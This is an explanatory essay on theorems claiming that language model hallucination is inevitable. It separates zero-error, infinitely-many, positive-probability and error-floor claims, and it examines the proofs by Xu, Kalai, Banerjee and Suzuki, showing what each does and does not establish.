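# Hallucination theorems: the impossibility of zero errors and the possibility of fewer

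## What can "hallucination is inevitable" mean?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, sometimes write false statements. Researchers call a false statement a hallucination when it is plausible and the model presents it as true. In 2023, a US judge fined a New York law firm $5,000 after a lawyer used ChatGPT to draft a brief that cited more than six invented cases, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating*.

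Developers have made hallucinations rarer but have not eliminated them. Since 2023, computer scientists have also published theorems about them, some in papers with "inevitable" or "must" in the title. Someone who hears that hallucination is inevitable may conclude that errors can never reach zero, that they cannot fall much below today's level, or that reducing them further is not worthwhile. These are separate conclusions, and proving one does not necessarily prove the others.

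### How a language model writes

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Given the opening of a sentence, it gives every possible next word a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. (The units are really tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words, but the difference does not matter here.) Multiplying these numbers gives the probability of a whole passage:

p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

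The bar means "given". In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) define a language model as simply a probability distribution over sequences of tokens. To produce text, the program repeatedly picks a next word and appends it. It can draw the word at random in proportion to the probabilities, or follow a fixed rule such as always taking the most probable word. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) lists random drawing among the causes of false output, because it occasionally selects an improbable word that leads away from the facts. The fixed rule avoids this but produces duller, more repetitive prose.

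Developers build a model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they adjust it until it gives high probability to a huge body of existing text. Nobody labels the sentences in that text as true or false, so the model learns to predict text, and it can do that well and still generate falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala illustrate this with a sentence about a named woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is predicting well, but a program that composes whole sentences of this sort from scratch will write falsehoods nearly every time.

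Post-training covers everything developers do to the model after pretraining. They show it examples of good answers, reward the answers that human raters prefer, and train it to decline some questions. Several theorems about "language models" apply only to the pretrained model. Kalai and Vempala's is one of them, and they warn readers not to conclude from it that hallucination is inevitable, since post-training can lower the rate.

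### What counts as a hallucination

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces how the meaning of "hallucination" has changed. In machine translation, it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers working on automatic summaries then applied it to any passage that the source document did not support, even a true one. Later it came to mean a false statement about the world. For agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps, it can now mean an inappropriate action.

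The same output can be a hallucination under one of these usages and correct under another. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that is given a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and is then asked where he lives. It replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summaries might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who studies general question answering might call it correct. For Liu and colleagues, the classification depends on what one takes as the reference world, how much of it the model can see, and which source takes priority when two conflict. Researchers have not agreed on these choices. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a survey by Maleki and colleagues, who searched fourteen bibliographic databases and found no consistent usage of the term.

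A theorem needs a more precise definition of hallucination. Theorists posit a ground truth, a function or set that fixes which answers count as correct, and this choice can decide part of the argument in advance. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) allows exactly one correct output for each input and counts every other output as a hallucination, including an honest "I don't know" unless that is the correct output. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) counts "I don't know" as a valid response. A model that answers every question with "I don't know" therefore never hallucinates under the second definition, but under the first it hallucinates on every question that has a substantive answer.

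### Four claims

"Hallucination is inevitable" can stand for at least four claims, each of which says more about practice than the one before it:

- The some-input claim: there is at least one question that the system answers wrongly.
- The infinitely-many claim: there are infinitely many such questions.
- The positive-probability claim: whatever the question, the chance of a wrong answer is above zero.
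- The floor claim: for questions drawn from a stated distribution, the error rate is at least r, where r is some definite number above zero.

The error rate is the probability that an answer is wrong when questions come from a stated distribution, which gives the probability of each possible question. A floor is a lower limit on that rate, proved under stated assumptions.

The order is rough, and the claims do not form a chain of logical implication. For example, a system that gets one popular question wrong and everything else right has a positive error rate, but it does not get infinitely many questions wrong.

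Refuting the some-input claim for a given system means showing that all its answers are right. That can be easy for a narrow program. For example, there are 8,100 ways to add one two-digit number to another, and a person with a spreadsheet can check them all. Nobody doubts that the claim describes existing general chatbots, since every one has been wrong about something. The more interesting claim is a zero-error impossibility, which is a proof that no system of a given kind is right on every possible input. A single error-free system of that kind would refute it. If abstaining is not an error, a model that always replies "I don't know" is enough to do so, which is why the definitions above matter. Xu and colleagues prove some-input and infinitely-many results for ground truths that they construct for the purpose.

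The claim that a model hallucinates on infinitely many inputs cannot be literally true of a chatbot with an input limit. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) points out that the text going into and coming out of a model always has finite length. With a fixed maximum length, the number of possible inputs is also finite, so the claim concerns an idealised model that accepts text of any length. It still has some value for real products, because they have far too many possible inputs for anyone to check one by one.

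The positive-probability claim follows from the last step of the calculation, which in most models gives every token a probability above zero. Every string, including every false one, therefore has a probability above zero too. Kalai and Vempala treat this as obvious and add that if the probability is small, hallucinations will be rare. If the chance of a wrong answer is one in a trillion and users ask a billion questions a day, they will see about one error every three years. Changing how the program picks its words can make the claim false. If the model gives the correct answer the highest probability and the program always takes the most probable answer, the chance of error on that question is zero. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, study only such deterministic models, partly on the ground that anyone trying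 to avoid hallucinations would reasonably output the one answer known to be good.

Only the floor claim contains a number that a buyer or a funder could use. Kalai and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. A trigram model, a type dominant in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from only the previous two. In the example, the model receives either "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same words beginning with "He", with equal probability. It must choose between the endings "her mind", which is correct after the first opening, and "his mind", which is correct after the second. Both openings finish with "out of", so the model has to give "her mind" the same probability, q, after either one. It is wrong with probability 1 − q after the "She" opening and q after the "He" opening, so its average error rate is one half, whatever q is.

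That 50% floor is proven, but it does not apply to a model that reads back as far as the first word. It also does not apply to a trigram model that only ever receives the "She" sentence, since that model can answer "her mind" every time. The number r depends on both the kind of system and the distribution of questions, so one tests a floor claim by sampling. If a theorem gives r = 20% and a system gets 100 of 1,000 randomly drawn questions wrong, its error rate is about 10%, give or take two percentage points. The theorem may still be correct, but at least one of its assumptions does not hold for that system on those questions.

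### One system, three error rates

The gap between the some-input claim and the floor claim shows up even in a system with no infinities and no randomness. Take a system that receives 1,000 types of question. It answers 900 types correctly every time and the other 100 wrongly every time. Its error rate is the sum

p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + p₁₀₀₀e₁₀₀₀

where pᵢ is the share of all questions that belong to type i, and eᵢ is 1 if the system fails on that type and 0 if it does not. The sum comes down to the total share of the 100 failing types. Nothing about the system fixes that share. It depends on what people ask.

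| How often users ask the failing types | Share of each failing type | Share of each other type | Error rate | Wrong answers per million questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost never | 0.0001% | 0.1111% | 0.01% | 100 |
| As often as the others | 0.1% | 0.1% | 10% | 100,000 |
| Much more often | 0.6% | 0.0444% | 60% | 600,000 |

If the failing types all concern the birthdays of obscure people, the top row could describe a general assistant and the bottom row the same software sold to genealogists. In every row, the some-input claim is true, while the infinitely-many and positive-probability claims are false. The positive-probability claim is false because the system never gives a wrong answer on 900 types. A floor claim with r = 10% holds in two rows and fails in the other by a factor of a thousand. Someone who knows only that the system fails on 100 types, or even that it must, cannot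 tell which row applies.

The middle row also illustrates the difference between a floor and reducible error, the part of the present error rate that better data, training, tools or incentives could remove. Suppose 30 of the failing types ask about birthdays that nobody recorded, and the other 70 ask about dates in an archive that the system has not read. Even the best possible system could only guess the unrecorded birthdays, and it would almost always guess wrong. If the system has to answer everything, the floor is about 3% and the reducible error about 7 percentage points.

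That floor depends on the requirement that the system answer everything. Abstention means answering "I don't know" or otherwise declining to give a definite answer, and coverage is the share of questions that a system answers. If the system abstains on 80 of the failing types and, unnecessarily, on 50 types it would have got right, it covers 87% of questions. It then gives wrong answers to 2% of all questions, which is below the supposed floor, and to 2.3% of the questions it answers.

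Those last two percentages differ only in the denominator, but on real tests the difference can be large. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The model o4-mini answered 99% of the questions, abstained on the rest, and got 75% of all the questions wrong. The later gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 48% and got 26% of all the questions wrong. Counting only the questions each model answered, o4-mini was wrong about 76% of the time and gpt-5-thinking-mini about 54%.

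### Calibration

Some lower bounds on hallucination depend on calibration, which is agreement between the probabilities a model assigns and the frequencies with which things occur. The standard illustration, which Kalai and Vempala take from the statistician Philip Dawid, is a weather forecaster. She is calibrated if it rained on about 30% of the days when she gave a 30% chance of rain, and if her other percentages match the frequency of rain in the same way.

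Calibration is a weak requirement. A forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. A model with no information about a person's birthday can be calibrated by giving each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, but if it has to name a date, it will be wrong 364 times in 365. Kalai and Vempala derive their lower bound on hallucination in pretrained models from this conflict between giving calibrated probabilities and having to produce an answer.

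### How the claims run together

OpenAI published its comparison on 5 September 2025, alongside a paper that proves a lower bound on errors by calibrated pretrained models. The post lists "Hallucinations are inevitable" as a common misconception and says they are not, because a model can abstain. It also says that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that anyone can find. This limits how many questions a model can answer correctly, but a model that is free to decline doesn't have to answer the rest wrongly. The headline of Computerworld's *OpenAI admits AI hallucinations are mathematically inevitable, not just engineering flaws* (2025), published later that month, omits both the restriction to pretrained models and the option of abstaining.

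Academic papers can overstate the theorems too. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) lists the theorems of Xu and colleagues in a table, with a column for what each implies about real models. It states the infinitely-many theorem accurately: for any set of models of a certain kind, there exists some ground truth on which they all fail infinitely often. But the next column gives the implication as "a persistent challenge across a vast range of inputs for any LLM". This omits "there exists some ground truth" and replaces "infinitely many" with a phrase that most readers will take to mean a large share. Cossio then recommends human oversight in critical uses because of this theoretical inevitability. The advice may well be good, but it has to be justified by how often models fail on the questions people ask them, which the theorem does not address.

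## What do the computability proofs establish?

Two of the papers behind the slogan base their proofs on computability theory, the study of which problems a computer program can solve at all. Xu and colleagues use a diagonal argument, a proof that builds a case differing from every item on a list in at least one place. *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This* (Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla, 2024) relies mainly on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop running. Both papers address whether errors can be zero, but neither derives an error rate.

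### The formal world

Xu and colleagues define a ground truth function f that gives the one correct output, f(s), for every string of text s. They call the set of all pairs (s, f(s)) a formal world. The function f can be any computable function, meaning that some program calculates it and halts on every input. It may give "fish" when the input asks what a shark is, but it doesn't have to match real-world facts.

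A model, in this setting, is also just a computable function from text to text. Its architecture plays no role. Training consists of showing it correct pairs one at a time, in any finite number and for any finite length of time. After i examples the model is in state i, written h⁽ⁱ⁾. The model hallucinates with respect to f if

for every i, there is some s such that h⁽ⁱ⁾(s) ≠ f(s).

Under this definition, a model hallucinates if no amount of training eliminates all its wrong answers. This differs greatly from the everyday meaning. A model hallucinates in this sense if it gets one obscure string wrong for ever, but not if it makes a billion mistakes during training and none afterwards.

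Xu and colleagues then prove three theorems:

- Theorem 1: for any list of models that a program can print out, there is a computable ground truth on which every model on the list hallucinates, in every state of training.
- Theorem 2: for any such list, there is a computable ground truth on which every state of every model is wrong on infinitely many inputs.
- Theorem 3: for any single computable model, there are computable ground truths that do the same to that model.

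The list can be infinite, as long as it is computably enumerable, meaning that a program could keep printing its items one by one. According to Xu and colleagues, every language model proposed so far runs in polynomial time (its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length), and a single computably enumerable list can contain all polynomial-time models.

### Three models and three questions

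A small example with three models in the list, three questions and whole-number answers illustrates the proof of Theorem 1. The proof sets the ground truth for the first question to the first model's answer plus 1, for the second question to the second model's answer plus 1, and for the third question to the third model's answer plus 1.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
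| Model A | **4** | 8 | 4 |
| Model B | 5 | **7** | 4 |
| Model C | 5 | 8 | **3** |
| Ground truth for Theorem 1 | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| Ground truth for Theorem 2 | 5 | 9 | 5 |

Under the first ground truth, each model misses exactly one question, the one where its answer is in bold. The other six answers don't affect the proof. The same recipe works for infinitely many models and questions if the correct answer to question n is always something other than model n's answer. A program can follow this recipe, so the resulting ground truth is computable.

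The proof of Theorem 2 is the same, except that the correct answer to question n must differ from the answers of all the first n models. This rules out only finitely many answers, so there is always one left to use. In the last row of the table, the correct answer is 1 more than the largest answer ruled out. Model A is then wrong on all three questions, model B on questions 2 and 3, and model C on question 3. (Model C also happens to be wrong on question 2.) If the table continues forever, model n is wrong on question n and every question after it.

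The construction looks circular because the correct answers depend on models that learn from those answers. Xu and colleagues deal with this by giving each training state of each model its own place on the list. They order the list so that the construction fixes all the answers a state trained on before it has to contradict that state.

The proof of Theorem 2 therefore shows more than the theorem states. Each model fails on every input past some point, so it can get only finitely many right. This rules out the possibility that the errors are infinite in number but rare among all inputs. Errors could still be rare in practice, because the proof guarantees nothing about the questions that come before a model's place on the list, and those could include every question anyone will ever ask. A model that memorised its first trillion examples would get all trillion right and could fail on everything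 afterwards. More training moves the point where the guaranteed failures begin, and the theorem establishes only that training never removes it.

### Which comes first, the model or the ground truth

Theorems 1 and 2 start with a list of models and then construct a ground truth on which every model in the list makes errors. The much stronger claim that a single computable ground truth would make every possible model err is false. Some program computes that ground truth, and by Xu and colleagues' definition that program is a model, one that is right on every input. It is absent from the list, just as a model D that answered 5, 8 and 4 is absent from the table above.

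The same reasoning shows that no program can list all computable models. If one could, Theorem 1 would produce a computable function that differs from every computable function, including itself. *Hallucination is Inevitable* avoids this problem in Theorem 3 by handling arbitrary models one at a time. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that computable models are countable, meaning that one could in principle number them 0, 1, 2 and so on, and then asserts that a program could do the numbering. This does not follow, because a program can number all program texts but cannot reliably remove the ones that run forever on some input. The paper's proof does work for narrower classes, such as all models that run within a stated time limit.

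Suzuki and colleagues do prove a version with the order reversed. In their Theorem 8, one ground truth makes every computable model wrong on infinitely many inputs. They number all the models, without requiring that a program could do so, and then build the ground truth much as in Theorem 2. This ground truth cannot be computable, because a program that computed it would be a model with no errors. Suzuki and colleagues don't consider this a defect, because nobody can guarantee that the truth about the real world is computable. They also prove that a model's probability of error can be made very small even though it is wrong on infinitely many inputs.

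| | Order | Can a program compute the ground truth? | Is some model right on every input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorems 1 and 2 | For each list, a ground truth | Yes | Yes, one that is not on the list |
| Theorem 3 | For each model, a ground truth | Yes | Yes, a different model |
| Theorem 8 | One ground truth for all models | No | No |

Xu and colleagues also prove a positive theorem, in an appendix, that gets far less attention. If a program can list a set of possible ground truths, then there is a model that can learn any one of them perfectly from finitely many examples. The model can do this by going down the list and adopting the first function that fits all the examples so far. Only finitely many wrong candidates come before the right function, and one well-chosen example can rule out each of them. Since a program can list all the functions computable in polynomial time, some model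 can learn any of those with no remaining errors.

### The halting problem

Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. This too follows from a diagonal argument. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that used the first to predict whether it would itself stop, and then did the opposite.

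The theorem quickly yields an impossibility result for language models. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) takes the correct answers to "Will this program halt?" as its ground truth and concludes that any standard model is wrong on infinitely many inputs. If a model made only finitely many mistakes, a programmer could correct them with a lookup table and would then have the program that Turing proved impossible. As in Theorem 8, one uncomputable ground truth makes every model err, but here the ground truth answers a question that a programmer might really ask. *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) treats the result for systems that must answer yes or no as an immediate consequence of work by Turing and Alonzo Church, and proves a related limit for systems that may abstain.

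Banerjee and colleagues try to get much more out of the halting problem. They argue that there is a non-zero chance of hallucination at every stage of a model's work: in its training data, in retrieving facts, in interpreting the user's request, in generating text and in checking the result. Their argument about generation has four steps:

1. No program can decide whether a language model will stop generating.
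2. So a model cannot know what it will generate.
3. So it can generate anything at all.
4. So it can generate hallucinations.

The first step is sound for an idealised model with unlimited memory. Banerjee and colleagues cite a result that transformers, the networks inside most current language models, can simulate any computer program, so predicting what every transformer will do would solve the halting problem. In practice, developers limit the length of the output, so generation always stops. The step from 2 to 3 fails even for the idealised model, because an output can be unpredictable and still always be true. For example, a program could work through all possible proofs from true axioms about whole numbers and print a statement only after finding a proof of it. No general method can tell in advance whether the program will ever print a given statement, but it never prints a false one.

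The arguments for the other stages also have problems. To show that training data is always incomplete, Banerjee and colleagues consider a model that says there are facts outside its training data. If the statement is false, the model has hallucinated. If it is true, they still count it as a hallucination because nothing in the data verifies it, though most people would call it a correct answer.

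For retrieval, the paper reduces a known undecidable problem, whether a program accepts a given input, to the problem of whether it accepts only that input. The reduction as written fails because a program can accept the given input and others too. It can be repaired by altering the program to reject every other input, which the paper does later for another purpose. But the repaired result concerns arbitrary programs, and the paper assumes a database that grows towards infinity, whereas looking up a record in a finite database is decidable.

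The fact-checking proof assumes an ideal model that gives a perfect response to every prompt, and it counts any difference from that response, even a single character, as a hallucination. The fact-checker in the proof has access to this ideal model, so it could replace the first model's answer with the perfect one, which the proof is supposed to rule out.

Banerjee and colleagues concede that better models may hallucinate less often. Only Turing's theorem still supports their claim that models will always hallucinate, and *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* applies that theorem more directly.

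### Is the formal world part of the real one?

Xu and colleagues extend their theorems to actual chatbots with a short argument. They write that the formal world is part of the real world and that real language models are computable, so nobody can eliminate hallucination in the real world. The second premise seems fine, but the first is doubtful because the ground truth in the theorems need not resemble anything real. If a model answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, the proof may define the ground truth so that "Paris" is wrong. The theorem guarantees that the model fails on at least one function, but not that it fails on the one that describes our world.

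A better version of the inference starts from the fact that the constructed ground truth is computable, so someone could write out the program for it and ask a chatbot what the program outputs for a given input. That question has a correct answer in the real world, but it is a new prompt, and the model's response to it need not match the response that the construction was designed to contradict. To guarantee an error, the question has to refer to itself, as in "Will your answer to this question be 'no'?" A system that must reply yes or no is wrong either way.

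The claim that a model must err on some input holds for real chatbots that have to give definite answers, as it does for people. The claim that it must err on infinitely many inputs does not carry over in the same way, because a product with a maximum input length can receive only finitely many questions. Some finite table therefore gives a right answer to every possible question that has one. Computability theory does not rule out a program containing that table. The obstacles are the table's size and the difficulty of finding out what belongs in it.

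*Hallucination is Inevitable* states in its abstract that models will inevitably hallucinate "if used as general problem solvers", but the conclusion about the real world lacks this condition. The inference is valid with the condition, because a system expected to solve every computable problem will get some of them wrong. In an email to Scientific American, Xu and colleagues made the stronger claim that for any model "there is a part of the real world that it cannot learn". The theorem supports this only if the real world contains the function on which that model fails.

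### A proof about every program

The diagonal argument applies to any function that halts on every input, including a spreadsheet formula or a chess program, so it isn't specific to language models. Imamura makes the same point about the halting version, which holds for neural, symbolic and mixed systems. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had already used a diagonal proof in the 1960s against the idea of a machine that could learn anything, as Sterkenburg (2018) discusses in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) uses a generalised form of the argument against an idealised method of universal prediction.

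Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, objected in Scientific American that a proof covering every program cannot explain why chatbots in particular make things up. He said the proof appeared correct but was too broad to give much insight into specific errors, and added that models hallucinate even on simple requests.

The best reply available to Xu and colleagues is that the theorems are deliberately broad. People talk about language models, unlike spreadsheets, as machines that can answer anything, and some hope that a large enough model will eventually be right about everything. The theorems refute that hope without anyone having to examine each new design. A bigger model is still a computable function, and so is a group of models that vote on an answer or a model that checks its own work. None of these can eliminate hallucination completely, as Xu and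 colleagues spell out for larger models, ensembles and prompts that ask a model to reason step by step.

This seems right within its limits, but anyone who argues it has to concede Kambhampati's point about explanation. Xu and colleagues concede it too, listing as a limitation that their work does not account for hallucinations on problems within a model's computational abilities. Their experiments, run between December 2023 and May 2024, illustrate how much that leaves out. They asked five models, including two versions of GPT-4, to list every string of a given length made from the letters a and b. The number of strings doubles with each extra letter, so a model that runs in polynomial time must eventually fail. Both versions of GPT-4 succeeded with strings of six letters and failed at seven. But the correct list at seven has only 128 strings and 896 characters, which a beginner's program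 can print instantly, so exponential growth does not explain the failure.

In a second experiment, Xu and colleagues asked the models to return the first, second or fifth character of a string. Their positive theorem shows that some model can learn this task perfectly, but all five models failed to return the fifth character reliably once the strings were 256 characters long. They suggest that the training data had too few examples of counting and indexing, or that the models had not reached the theoretical limits of their abilities. Under either explanation the error was reducible, and the impossibility theorems do not apply to it.

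### What Xu and colleagues recommend

They mainly recommend that nobody let a language model make safety-critical decisions automatically without external aids. These aids are programmed restrictions on its output, lists of tasks it must never fully automate, databases and human control. They also want users to scrutinise its answers on mathematics and logic, and call for research and regulation to establish the limits of what models can safely do.

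The rule about safety-critical decisions does not quite follow from the theorems, although Xu and colleagues describe it as a direct corollary. The theorems show that a model is wrong somewhere, and if that were enough to disqualify it, every other automatic system would be disqualified too, including the programmed restrictions. Xu and colleagues also argue that Theorem 3 does not apply to a model with a search engine or a database, because such a model learns about the ground truth from something other than training examples. This is true of the theorem as they set it up, but a model with a fixed set of tools is still a program, and the diagonal construction yields another ground truth that the combination gets wrong. The tools are useful because they can supply correct answers to the questions people ask, which no theorem rules out.

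Elsewhere the paper is less absolute than its title. Xu and colleagues describe using a language model as a trade-off between precision and efficiency, and they accept occasional errors where speed matters more. They are optimistic that the severity of hallucination "may be controlled and reduced for many applications". They list quantifying the risk of hallucination on real-world problems as an open problem and suggest probabilistic methods for it.

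## Can a model fail on infinitely many inputs and still almost never fail?

It can, if the inputs it fails on are rare enough. Suzuki and colleagues prove that even when the ground truth makes every model wrong on infinitely many inputs, a model's error rate can be arbitrarily low. They conclude in their subtitle that the "innate" inevitability of hallucinations cannot explain the practical problems of language models.

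They illustrate this with whole numbers. Toss a fair coin and count the heads before the first tail. The count is 0 with probability 1/2, 1 with probability 1/4, and in general k with probability (1/2)^(k+1). The probability that it is m or more is

(1/2)^(m+1) + (1/2)^(m+2) + … = (1/2)^m

Infinitely many numbers are 10 or more, but the chance that the count is one of them is only 1 in 1,024. The chance that it is 40 or more is below one in a trillion.

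The errors in their version of the diagonal proof, where model k is wrong on question k and every later one, follow the same pattern. Suppose users ask question i with probability (1/2)^i. Model k then has an error rate of at least (1/2)^(k−1). This lower bound is 100% for model 1 and less than one in a trillion for model 41. Every model has a positive error rate, but no single positive lower bound holds for all of them, because for any number N, some model answers the first N questions correctly.

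### What the theorem guarantees

Suzuki and colleagues write the error rate of a model h as

HP_μ(h) = Pr(h(S) ∉ F₀(S))

Here S is a question drawn from a distribution μ, and F₀(S) is the set of acceptable answers. Each question must have at least one acceptable answer and, unlike in Xu and colleagues' setup, may have several. For a question that mathematicians have shown cannot be settled from their usual axioms, an acceptable answer could be that nobody can prove or disprove the statement from those axioms.

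Their main result, Theorem 21, is that there is a training procedure A with the following property. For every ground truth F₀, every distribution μ and any positive ε_H and ε_T, there is a number m̄ such that

Pr(HP_μ(A(T)) < ε_H) ≥ 1 − ε_T

whenever the training set T has at least m̄ examples. The allowance ε_T covers bad luck in drawing the training set. With both allowances at 1%, at least 99% of such training sets would produce a model with an error rate below 1%.

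The theorem assumes that the training questions are independent draws from μ, the distribution of questions users will ask, and that every training answer is acceptable. Suzuki and colleagues admit that the second assumption is strong, but say the argument still works if the most frequent answer to each question is acceptable.

Knowing m̄ in advance also requires a bound on how long questions are, such as a guarantee that at least 99% have no more than 200 characters. Without such a bound, a sufficient m̄ still exists for each distribution, but no single number works for all of them.

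The theorem assumes nothing about grammar or meaning, and it doesn't require the ground truth to be computable. Suzuki and colleagues avoid such assumptions so that a defender of the impossibility theorems can't object that language might not satisfy them.

### Learning by rote

The proof uses a training procedure that Suzuki and colleagues call Rote Memorizer, which they don't propose for practical use. It stores every training question with its answer. The resulting model returns the stored answer when a user asks one of those questions, and an empty string otherwise.

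To see why it works, set both allowances to ε:

1. Choose a length n such that users ask longer questions with probability below ε/2. Ignore those questions.
2. Only finitely many strings have length n or less. Call their number k. Ignore the least probable of them too, as many as possible while their total probability stays below ε/2.
3. Each remaining question has a probability of at least ε/2k. The chance that m training examples all miss a particular one is at most (1 − ε/2k)^m, which is no more than e^(−mε/2k).
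4. The chance that they miss any of the remaining questions is therefore at most k × e^(−mε/2k), which shrinks towards zero as m grows.

If the training set misses none of them, the procedure can fail only on the ignored questions, whose total probability is below ε.

All of these failures are blank replies. Rote Memorizer never hallucinates in the ordinary sense, because it outputs only stored answers, which are correct, or a blank. The formal definition, however, counts a blank as a hallucination unless a blank is acceptable. The share of questions that Rote Memorizer can't answer becomes arbitrarily small.

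### Twenty characters and 10³⁴ examples

Proposition 26 in the paper gives a sufficient number of examples:

m̄ = (|Σ|^(n+1) / δ) × ln(|Σ|^(n+1) / 2δ), rounded up

|Σ| is the number of characters in the alphabet, and δ is the largest share of questions that could be longer than n characters. It has to be less than half of the smaller allowance. (The proposition as printed has Σ*, the infinite set of all strings, in place of Σ. The proof has the version above.)

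Suppose the alphabet has 26 letters and a space, and n is 20, the length of "who was ada lovelace". Then |Σ|^(n+1) alone is 27²¹, or about 1.1 × 10³⁰. With both allowances at 1% and δ at 0.4%, the formula gives about 2 × 10³⁴ examples. A computer reading a billion of them every second would need roughly 50 million times the age of the universe. The formula overestimates the number of possible strings, since only about 4.4 × 10²⁸ have 20 characters or fewer, but even with that exact count the same proof requires almost 10³³ examples.

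Even a cleverer procedure could not guarantee a low error rate without an enormous training set. Suzuki and colleagues show this with a no-free-lunch theorem, which says that no learning method does well on every possible problem. Suppose someone assigns answers to strings at random from a huge range of possible answers, and users ask all the strings equally often. The answers in the training set then give no information about the others. If the training set covers at most half of the strings, any procedure has to guess the rest and will almost always guess wrong, so its error rate averages about one half or more. Since this is an average over ground truths, at least one ground truth must give the procedure an error rate that high. In the 20-character case, if the only guarantee is that 99.6% of questions fit within that length, this argument applies to every training set of fewer than about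 2 × 10²⁸ examples.

The same reasoning shows why a developer can't fix the amount of data in advance without the bound on length. For any number of training examples m, some distribution is spread evenly over more than 2m strings, so the training set will miss at least half of them. Suzuki and colleagues don't think needing the bound matters much in practice, because a developer can measure how long questions are without knowing anything about language.

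They also insist that these numbers are not estimates for real models. The numbers are so high because the theorem allows ground truths in which the answer to "who was ada lovelace" has no bearing on the answer to "tell me about ada lovelace". Real questions are related, and a model that has learned the relations doesn't need to see every wording. In slides for a 2025 talk, Suzuki and colleagues call their worst-case analysis "too pessimistic" for typical situations. They add that a better bound would need assumptions that fit natural language, which would be difficult to find. Wu, Grama and Szpankowski also conclude, in a different framework, that training data alone is not enough for a generative model to learn without hallucinating.

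The theorem therefore gives no realistic estimate of how much data a chatbot needs. The true requirement must be far below 10³⁴ examples, since existing models answer many questions correctly after training on much less, but the proof doesn't show how far below.

### Errors that engineers already ignore

Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that it is not a mathematical question whether an infinite but improbable set of errors matters. They argue that engineers already treat such errors as negligible, citing the source coding theorem of Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory.

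The theorem is about compressing long messages. If each symbol carries H bits of information on average, m independent symbols can be compressed into slightly more than mH bits, and the risk of losing information becomes negligible as m grows. The method assigns codes only to the likely messages and loses the rest, however many there are.

*Lossy Compression*, a page of notes hosted by Stanford University, describes a compression scheme that fails on nearly every possible message but rarely fails in use. A message of one million bits records which inhabitants of a city of a million have won a lottery jackpot, with a 1 for each winner. Any position in the message can be written in 20 bits, so 100 bits are enough to list up to five winners. The scheme fails when there are more than five, which happens only about 6 times in 10,000 if the city has one winner on average. Yet it can record only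 about 8 × 10²⁷ different messages, while the number of possible messages has more than 300,000 digits.

This is a good argument against judging a system by the number of inputs on which it fails, but a weaker argument that hallucinations are negligible. An engineer who designs a compression scheme usually knows the statistics of the messages, and can have the program detect messages outside the likely set and send them uncompressed. A chatbot's developer knows less about future questions, and the chatbot often gives no sign that its answer is wrong.

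### Who could afford the training data?

Theorem 21 establishes that suitable data and a suitable algorithm exist. Suzuki and colleagues say this holds whether or not anyone could realistically prepare them. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* treats the amount of data required as a separate limit, because even functions a model can learn may require more examples than anyone can collect.

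This is a serious objection to reading the theorem as a forecast. The slides end by advising that "We should simply continue to improve the dataset and algorithm!" That advice does not follow from the proof, which uses only memorisation and needs an astronomical amount of data. It may still be good advice, but it needs support from evidence about what improvements require and achieve.

The objection does not save the diagonal argument, however. If a model fails because nobody could collect enough examples, the cause is a shortage of data, and that would be true even if the ground truth were computable and simple to write down. Suzuki and colleagues attribute practical hallucinations to the dataset or the algorithm, and they count excessive computing time as a problem with the algorithm. Those categories are so broad that they exclude little besides uncomputability, so a developer learns almost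 nothing from them about what to fix.

### When the questions change

The guarantee also depends on users asking the kinds of questions that were in the training data. Suzuki and colleagues leave mismatched distributions outside the scope of their paper, and Bowen Xu bases his reply on this point in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*. He agrees that errors can become rare when training and use match, but argues that a general assistant faces tasks that weren't specified when it was built, in a future that may not resemble the past. He borrows Bertrand Russell's example of a turkey that is fed at the same time every day and expects this to continue, until one day it is slaughtered.

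Bowen Xu separates two kinds of hallucination. In false memorisation, the model contradicts a fact in its training data, an error that developers can in principle correct. In false generalisation, which he considers inevitable, the model wrongly extends what it has learned to a new case. A second model trained to detect the errors would not solve the problem, because it too would be given unfamiliar cases.

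His argument shows that past data can't guarantee future accuracy. It doesn't show that errors will be common, and he gives no error rate. He also accepts that more data and careful optimisation can make hallucinations negligible in a narrow enough domain.

The objection still matters for anyone relying on Theorem 21, and how much depends on how the frequency of each question changes after training. If no question becomes more than 1,000 times as common as it was in training, an error rate of one in a million can rise to at most one in 1,000. If users start asking questions that had no chance of appearing in training, there is no such limit. Rote Memorizer would then return more blanks, but a model that always produces an answer might produce more falsehoods.

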